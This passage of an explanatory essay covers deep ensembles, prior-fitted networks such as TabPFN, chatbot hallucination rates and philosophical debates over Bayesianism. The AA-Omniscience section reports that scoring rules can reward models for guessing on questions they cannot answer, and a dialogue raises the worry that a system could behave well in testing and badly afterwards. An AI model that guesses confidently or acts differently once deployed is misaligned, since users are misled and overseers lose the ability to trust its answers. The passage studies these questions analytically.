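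An ensemble can perform well whether or not its networks have anything to do with the posterior, so good performance is not evidence of good Bayesian inference. Researchers disagree about whether ensembles approximate the posterior. Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that they do. A bell curve around one trained network covers only one of the posterior's peaks, whereas an ensemble includes networks from several peaks but doesn't account for their widths. If networks from different peaks disagree more than networks from the same peak, using several peaks captures more of the Bayesian average.

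An ensemble's spread can differ from the posterior's, even in linear regression. With one weight and the two data points above, every network that trains to the peak of the posterior ends with a weight of 1.33, wherever it starts. Ten such networks therefore have zero spread, while the posterior's standard deviation is 0.41. In a large network, the ensemble's spread comes from the bumpy shape of the loss and the random starts, and neither has a fixed relation to the amount of data.

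The starting weights can also act as an unintended prior. In the molecule model with a fluorine input that is always zero in training, the training data produce no gradient for the fluorine weight. Without weight decay, each network keeps its random starting value, so the ensemble's uncertainty about fluorine is the spread of the starting weights. With weight decay, every network's fluorine weight shrinks towards zero and the uncertainty disappears, although the data contain no information about fluorine. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as a method from 2020, pull each network towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, so the fluorine weights end up spread as widely as the prior.

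The comparison with HMC by Izmailov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If HMC sampled the posterior well, the 50-network ensemble that beat it on corrupted images did not approximate the posterior closely. That difference from the posterior is an advantage for someone who only wants good predictions.

An ensemble of k models takes k times the computation of a single model, both for training and for each prediction. This is practical for five or ten small image classifiers, but the developer of a large language model could use the same computation for one much larger model, which would probably predict better. Some methods reduce the computation by sharing most of it among the ensemble's members. Snapshot ensembles save several copies of the model from a single training run, raising and lowering the step size so that the copies have different weights. BatchEnsemble shares one set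 of weights among all members and adjusts each layer for each member with two short lists of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a million weights, ten members add only 2% to the storage. However, this sharing limits how much the members' predictions can differ.

### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network turns Bayesian prediction itself into a task that a network can learn. Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. One training step goes as follows:

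1. Draw a random rule from a simulator, along with a table of inputs.
2. Use the rule to generate labels for every row, and hide the label of one row.
3. Feed the whole table to the network, which outputs a probability distribution for the hidden label.
4. Compute the loss on the hidden label and update the network's weights, as in ordinary training.

The next step uses a new rule and a new table. After training on millions of tables, the engineer freezes the weights. To make a prediction on real data, a person gives the network the labelled rows and a new row as one input, and a single forward pass returns the prediction.

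The coin with three possible biases shows why the result is Bayesian. The simulator picks one of the three biases with equal probability and flips the coin ten times, and the network predicts the eleventh flip. Among the simulated tables with seven heads in the first ten flips, the biases appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so the eleventh flip is heads in 63% of those tables. An output of 0.63 therefore gives the lowest average loss on them, and it equals the Bayesian model average. The network can learn this output by ordinary maximum likelihood on simulated data, without anyone computing the posterior or the evidence.

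*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the network's uncertainty depends closely on the design of the simulator, which serves as the prior. Using a simulator avoids much of the difficulty of writing a prior over weights, because people can describe plausible data sets far more easily than plausible weights.

The best-known prior-fitted networks are Prior Labs' TabPFN models, which work on tables of data. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the simulator that generates the training data. It picks the numbers of rows and columns, then draws a random diagram of variables linked by arrows. Variables with no incoming arrows get random values, and each of the others is a random function of the variables that point to it. The simulator then picks some variables as inputs and one as the label, and applies some processing. The network trained on more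 than eight trillion tokens of this data.

If a pattern is rare in the simulator, the network predicts it badly. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with high-frequency oscillations, so Prior Labs improved how the simulator generates them for TabPFN-3. It also added dates and locations to the simulator, along with test rows that differ from the training rows. For medical and economic questions about cause and effect, *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that a simulator that differs from reality can distort the estimated effects.

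The size limits have risen quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from September, gives these figures:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1 million | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

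For TabPFN-3, the earlier report had claimed leading performance on a million rows only for tables of up to 200 columns.

The Gaussian process needed 8 terabytes for a million rows. TabPFN-3 reads a training table of that size in about 107 seconds on one graphics chip and stores a summary of about 7 gigabytes. Each new row then takes at most a few milliseconds. By default, it repeats this with eight differently processed versions of the table and averages the results. Beyond 128,000 rows, the computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so a billion rows would take a million times as long as a million rows.

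TabPFN-3.5 led TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets, when Prior Labs released it. By November, the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) showed Kumo-Tabular ahead of TabPFN-3.5 by 1,957 Elo points to 1,859. A gap that size means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons, though the error ranges overlap. On BeyondArena, a benchmark with less tidy data, carefully tuned ordinary networks still did best on large tables, data ordered in time, and groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matched these networks on time-ordered and grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows.

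Predictions can be accurate without matching the exact Bayesian ones. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) built a simulator where MCMC could closely approximate the exact predictions. The simulator generated data from small neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 units and a bell-curve prior on the weights. They trained a prior-fitted network from scratch on the simulated data and compared it with 24 MCMC chains for each data set. MCMC predicted slightly better, and the gap was widest for table sizes that the simulator had rarely produced.

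When Hülskamp and colleagues trained several prior-fitted networks from different random starts, the networks continued to disagree even when they were larger or trained on much more simulated data. Averaging an ensemble of them consistently improved the predictions, while sampling their weights or fitting a variational posterior with IVON added little. So a prior-fitted network, which is a single setting of the weights, has some epistemic uncertainty that its output does not include.

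Another test, which needs no reference, checks whether a model's current prediction equals the average of its predictions after each possible next observation, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian starts with all biases of a coin equally likely and sees seven heads in ten flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 2/3. It would rise to 9/13 after a head and fall to 8/13 after a tail, and the weighted average of these is exactly 2/3. Exact Bayesian predictions always have this property, called the martingale property, because imagined data cannot change what one expects. *PFN-TS* (2026) notes that TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, do not satisfy it exactly. In the experiments of *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), prior-fitted networks became slightly too confident during the first few imagined examples and then stabilised.

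*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training lets the network learn from the inputs of the row it has to predict, as well as from the labelled rows. If the simulator relates inputs to the rule that generates the labels, an unusual input is evidence about that rule. This is harmless when there are plenty of labelled data, but when real data fall outside the simulator's range, it can make the network fit the inputs better and the labels worse.

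### What a single large network still offers

Training a language model resembles training a prior-fitted network, with documents from the web in place of simulated tables. At each point in a document, the model predicts the next token from the preceding text. In principle, it could learn to do something close to Bayesian inference about properties of the document such as its language, its subject and its author's opinions. But *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* reports that a 2024 study found language models do poorly on the martingale test.

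Their probabilities can still be well calibrated on average, since training for roughly one epoch directly lowers the loss on new text. But a next-token probability combines uncertainty that more training data could resolve with uncertainty that it could not. After "The bridge opened in", a model might give "1931" a probability of 0.3 because the training text seldom mentioned the bridge. After "My favourite colour is", it might give "blue" the same probability because people have different favourites.

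For example, one coin is known to be fair, and a second is drawn from a bag in which all biases are equally common. The correct probability of heads on the first flip is 0.5 for both. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the second, because a first head is evidence that the second coin favours heads. The probability of heads on the first flip cannot distinguish the coins, but the joint probability of several flips can.

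A check that takes little computation can catch some inputs that are unfamiliar to a trained network. The engineer records where the training examples fall in the last hidden layer and flags any new input that lands far from all of them. This takes one network and one forward pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several such methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as good as methods that need much more computation. The check fails if the network maps the fox to the same place as a cat.

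A chatbot can also decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines the other 16 has a rate of 24/40, or 60%.

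In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A high rate does not mean that a model has learned few facts, because GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. Size does not explain the rate either, since a small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8%.

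As far as is publicly known, none of these models averages over a posterior on its weights, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than ten. This suggests that how developers train a model to respond matters a great deal. The rate can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

Scoring rules can encourage developers to build models that guess. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores more on average than a refusal. The main AA-Omniscience score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives none for a refusal, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. By the end of 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it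 answered about 12% wrongly, which would make its hallucination rate more than half. So even the model with the best overall score can guess on most of the questions it cannot answer. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original version of the test.

This test records whether a model answered, not its epistemic uncertainty over weights. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. If two models had learned equally little about a topic, one might decline only because its developer rewarded declining. Nobody has measured how much predictions vary across the weight settings that fit the training data in a model of this size. A low hallucination rate is still useful, because a user can act on a refusal.

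In the table, d is the number of columns for linear regression, n is the number of examples, and k is the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | What it can represent | Uncertainty it yields | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression | Weighted sums of columns chosen in advance | Exact, if the model is right | nd² + d³ operations |
| Gaussian process | Smooth functions, with a similarity measure chosen in advance | Exact, if the model is right | n² numbers in memory, n³/3 operations |
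| Bayesian last layer, subnetwork or adapter | As much as the full network | Approximate or exact for the chosen part, none for the frozen part | One training run, plus a small fit |
| Deep ensemble | As much as the full network | Disagreement among k networks, with a disputed link to the posterior | k training runs, k predictions per case |
| Prior-fitted network | Patterns like the simulator's, in tables of up to about a million rows | Close to Bayesian under the simulator's prior | One very long training run, then one pass per data set |
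| Single large network | The widest range, including text and images | Output probabilities that mix noise with ignorance | One training run, one prediction per case |

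## What the cost implies for Bayesianism as a standard of reasoning

As a view about reasoning in general, Bayesianism can mean that ideal beliefs follow Bayes' rule, so that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power could do no better. It can also mean that a good learner should compute by Bayes' rule, or come as close to it as possible. The difficulty of scaling Bayesian neural networks is directly relevant only to the second claim, because an ideal can be correct even if nobody has the computing power to reach it.

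*Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (Yudkowsky, 2018) explains the difference with a maze. Every maze that has a way out has a shortest path, whether or not the walker knows it. A walker with a poor memory may still do best by keeping one hand on the wall, though this usually takes longer. Yudkowsky regards Bayes' rule as the same kind of fact as the shortest path, because no other way of updating on the evidence has a better expected score.

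Suppose the coin with three possible biases lands heads seven times in ten flips. Predicting heads with probability 0.63, the Bayesian average, gives an expected log-loss of 0.658 nats on the next flip, the lowest possible. Predicting 0.70, the maximum likelihood answer, gives 0.668. The Bayesian average is the best prediction however much computation it takes. But the expected loss is calculated from the prior, so someone who starts with a different prior will get a different best prediction.

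### Studying algorithms that people can run

In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researchers Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Daniel Filan argue about both claims. Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on Bayesian machine learning, defends frequentism in the sense of taking an algorithm that turns data into an answer and studying how well it performs. On this view, a theory of reasoning should be about algorithms people can run. He says frequentists have won "an absolute victory" in machine learning because Bayesian methods need far more computation for the same or worse results.

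The part about computation is right, but "the same or worse" is too strong. The long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs by Izmailov and colleagues classified normal test images clearly better than a single trained network did.

Filan agrees that Bayesian methods work badly in machine learning, but does not think this vindicates frequentism. Filan worries that developers are building dangerous systems without understanding how their algorithms will behave in new situations. Trying algorithms and keeping those that work is not enough if one might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, so a theory should guide the choice of algorithm as well as describe it. Filan thinks Bayesianism is the best a reasoner can do without limits on computation, on what it can prove or on its knowledge of itself, and that reasoners with those limits should look for less demanding ways to get its benefits.

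In a closing statement that Garriga-Alonso endorsed, Filan credits frequentism with describing algorithms that people can run, without being too dogmatic about their form. Filan argues that Bayesianism, strictly speaking, applies only where computation is unlimited, and that it focuses too narrowly on algorithms that maintain probability distributions and update them by likelihood ratios. The statement concludes that future theories should describe real algorithms and also give useful guidance.

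This amounts to giving up the second claim. They still disagree about the first, because Garriga-Alonso thinks that some states of belief are not probability distributions, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. For example, someone who has never thought about a question may have no probability for the answer.

### Whose success neural networks are

Garriga-Alonso's best evidence is that engineers train neural networks by maximum likelihood, a frequentist method. A commenter on the dialogue objected that networks are not a success for any statistical theory, since statistical learning theory did not predict that they would work. Garriga-Alonso largely accepted this. Classical frequentist analysis would predict that a model with so many weights will overfit, and Garriga-Alonso suggested that networks do well because gradient descent is too poor an optimiser to find the maximum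 of the likelihood. Frequentists can at least begin to analyse such a method, but strict Bayesianism does not cover procedures that do not update a prior.

Another commenter proposed a Bayesian explanation, in which gradient descent favours solutions that take up more of the space of possible weights. Garriga-Alonso replied that a preference for some solutions is not necessarily a prior. Garriga-Alonso also pointed out that the Gaussian process that closely matched trained networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments predicts less well than the networks do, so the resemblance cannot explain why the networks work so well.

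Radford Neal accepts that close approximations to Bayesian inference are very difficult to compute for large image and language models, but considers some Bayesian methods better in practice than the alternatives on many small and medium-sized problems. Neal also argues that Bayesian analysis was the better guide to what would work. Thirty years before these comments, while Neal was showing that infinitely wide networks with suitable priors do not overfit, some frequentist statisticians were discussing how to test whether a network with three hidden units needed a fourth.

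Neal was right to favor large networks, but the argument was about averaging over the posterior. It did not predict that maximum likelihood training would be good enough for large networks. In the comment, Neal attributes the success of recent large models more to trial and error than to any statistical theory.

### Wald's complete class theorem

A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald seems to imply that every good method is Bayesian. It concerns decision rules, which are procedures that turn data into an answer. A rule's risk under a hypothesis is its average loss if that hypothesis is true. One rule dominates another if its risk is lower under at least one hypothesis and higher under none. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

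Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and we have to say which after one flip. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong answer.

| Rule | Errors if the bias is 0.3 | Errors if the bias is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Always answer 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Answer 0.7 after heads, 0.3 after tails | 30% | 30% |
| Answer 0.3 after heads, 0.7 after tails | 70% | 70% |

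The last rule is inadmissible because following the flip is better whether the bias is 0.3 or 0.7, so no prior makes that rule the best choice. Each of the other three rules is best under some prior. Someone who gives a bias of 0.7 a prior probability between 30% and 70% should follow the flip. Below 30%, they should answer 0.3 whatever the flip shows, and above 70% they should answer 0.7.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, set out the conditions under which every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior. This is true whenever the number of hypotheses and the losses are finite. With infinitely many hypotheses, the theorem also requires, roughly, that the hypotheses form a closed and bounded set and that the risk change smoothly from one hypothesis to the next.

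Even simple problems can fail to meet these conditions. Suppose we measure an unknown number once, with a standard error of 1, and want a small squared error. The maximum likelihood estimate is the measurement itself, x. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with variance K, the Bayesian estimate is K/(K + 1) × x, which is 0.99x when K is 100. The two estimates agree only in the limit as K goes to infinity. The maximum likelihood estimate is admissible here, but no prior produces it. Under further conditions that Duanmu and Roy describe, every admissible rule is at least a limit of Bayesian rules.

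Maximum likelihood is a limit of Bayesian rules, but it can be inadmissible, meaning that another rule is never worse on average and sometimes better. If we measure 100 unknown numbers once each, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the maximum likelihood estimates have an average total squared error of 100, whatever the true numbers are. The James–Stein rule multiplies every measurement by 1 − 98/(sum of the squared measurements). Its average error is below 100 for every set of true numbers, and is only 2 if they are all zero. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that a Bayesian who estimates the width of the prior from the data gets almost the same rule. So Bayesian thinking can lead to a better method that takes almost no computation, although a strict Bayesian would have fixed the prior beforehand.

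Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, removed the extra conditions by allowing priors that give some hypotheses an infinitely small but positive probability. With such priors, the link between admissible and Bayesian rules holds in general.

### Why the theorem does not supply a prior

*The Bayesian Way* calls results like these "a compelling justification" for Bayesian methods, but the theorem only guarantees that a suitable prior exists. The usual proof for a finite number of hypotheses is geometric. Each rule is a point on a graph with one axis per hypothesis, and its coordinates are its risks under those hypotheses. The rules and their random mixtures fill a region, and the admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. The slope of a straight line that touches the region at one of these points gives the prior odds.

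In the coin example, we can read the prior off a graph with two axes. If each of the 17,457 weights in Neal's molecule network takes up 16 bits, the weights have about 10⁸⁴⁰⁸¹ possible settings, and the graph would need an axis for each. To find a training method's coordinate on one axis, we would have to generate many data sets from that setting of the weights, train a network on each and average the losses. Anyone who could do this for every setting could score all the hypotheses directly. Even after finding the prior, we would still have to compute the posterior.

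The theorem also doesn't account for the computation each rule requires. Duanmu and Roy write that a dominated rule should be eliminated, "computational issues notwithstanding". For large networks, computation limits which rules anyone can use, so an engineer who trains by an inadmissible method may not have enough compute to run the rule that dominates it.

Some admissible rules are useless. For example, always answering 0.3 ignores the coin, yet it is both admissible and Bayesian. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a LessWrong post, makes this point about rules that always give the same answer. It also argues that the ideal itself lacks properties a good reasoner should have, such as 95% intervals that contain the truth about 95% of the time. Suppose a Bayesian's prior for some quantity is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the truth is 5, and the measurement has a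 standard error of 1. The Bayesian's 95% interval will contain the truth only about 1% of the time. Such intervals are right 95% of the time on average over truths drawn from the prior, but a frequentist wants a guarantee for every possible truth, and more computing power would not settle this disagreement.

### Steinhardt's case against Bayesian optimality

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) that Wald's theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian. A local optimum is an admissible rule, meaning one that no other rule dominates, and many such rules are bad. Steinhardt would rather have a slightly inadmissible rule that is close to the best one than an admissible rule that is far from it. He therefore rejects even the common fallback that Bayesian methods are optimal except for the computation they require.

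Steinhardt also doubts that approximating Bayes' rule is generally a good way to deal with limited computation. One counterexample is a linear model with many inputs, only a few of which matter. If 20 out of 1,000 inputs matter, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20, and an exact Bayesian calculation would have to sum over all of them. A standard frequentist method instead minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This method runs quickly, and if the inputs are random, it almost always finds the right weights.

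Yudkowsky replied beneath the essay that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox of algorithms. He argued that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why, and that the frequentist method in this case was just an efficient way to find a good point on a Bayesian landscape. To refute the theory, he said, Steinhardt would need a case where it gives wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior.

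Accepting this reply means giving up the second claim to keep the first. The Bayesian explanation is also incomplete in this case. The penalty does correspond to a prior, the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, and the method finds the peak of the posterior. But that posterior gives zero probability to any weight being exactly zero, so averaging over it would lose the exact zeros that make the method useful.

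Steinhardt's preferred alternative is online learning. Suppose a billion advisers tell us how to bet on a series of horse races. We give each adviser a weight, follow the weighted average of their advice, and after each race multiply every adviser's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a small constant. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then by a standard bound, our total loss after T races with N advisers exceeds the best adviser's by at most about √(T × ln N / 2). With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, that is 322, or 0.03 per race. The bound holds for any sequence of results, even one chosen by an opponent.

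This guarantee does not assume that the prior is right, which is an advantage. But with log-loss and η set to 1, the update is exactly Bayes' rule, as Steinhardt notes for a similar method. This update also has the same scaling problem, because it stores one weight per adviser, which is manageable for a billion advisers but not for the 10⁸⁴⁰⁸¹ settings of Neal's network. Online learning has gradient-based methods that take less computation, but their standard guarantees require a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. Frequentists therefore have no such guarantee for ordinary training of large networks either.

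### What an approximation keeps

When exact inference takes too much computation, a Bayesian can approximate it. But Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, who work on probabilistic machine learning, warn in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (2021) that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule apply only to exact inference. One of these, the Dutch book argument, shows that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't, losing 20p either way. Steinhardt was unimpressed by this argument, comparing it to asking a successful trader to check that no subset of the trades loses money.

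Bruinsma and colleagues point out that variational inference gives different answers from the rules of probability, so it loses this protection. They recommend testing approximations on problems where the true answer is known, and on data like those the user cares about.

The argument that Bayesian inference predicts well holds up better under approximation. A prediction's extra expected loss is the KL divergence from the Bayesian average to that prediction. In the coin example, predicting 0.70 instead of 0.63 adds only 0.01 nats, and predicting 0.65 adds less than 0.001. So a close approximation is still useful, provided that the prior is reasonable. For large networks, however, nobody can calculate how close an approximation is.

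A broader objection is that the ideal has little to do with thinking. *Against strong bayesianism* (2023) compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every answer in a giant table. Blockhead could give perfect answers, but studying it would teach us little about intelligence. Similarly, an ideal Bayesian would have to simulate every possible universe, which is different from reasoning with limited time. Yudkowsky would reply that engineers learn from the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build, because comparing a real engine with it shows where heat is being wasted.

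Work in machine learning gives some support to both. Prior-fitted networks are a good example of what Filan recommends, since they approximate the Bayesian average through ordinary maximum likelihood training. In the cold-posterior dispute, however, researchers had to work out what was wrong with their model before the theory could help.

*Some issues with Bayesian epistemology*, an essay on an econometrics blog, explains why it is difficult to repair the Bayesian ideal by making each decision account for the computation it requires. Estimating how long a calculation will take is itself a calculation, as is deciding whether to make that estimate, and so on without end. Approximation does not always help, because some Bayesian problems are hard even to approximate. In practice, an engineer stops the regress with a rule of thumb, such as training until the loss on held-out examples stops falling.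 Such a rule may work very well, but the evidence for it comes from trying it.
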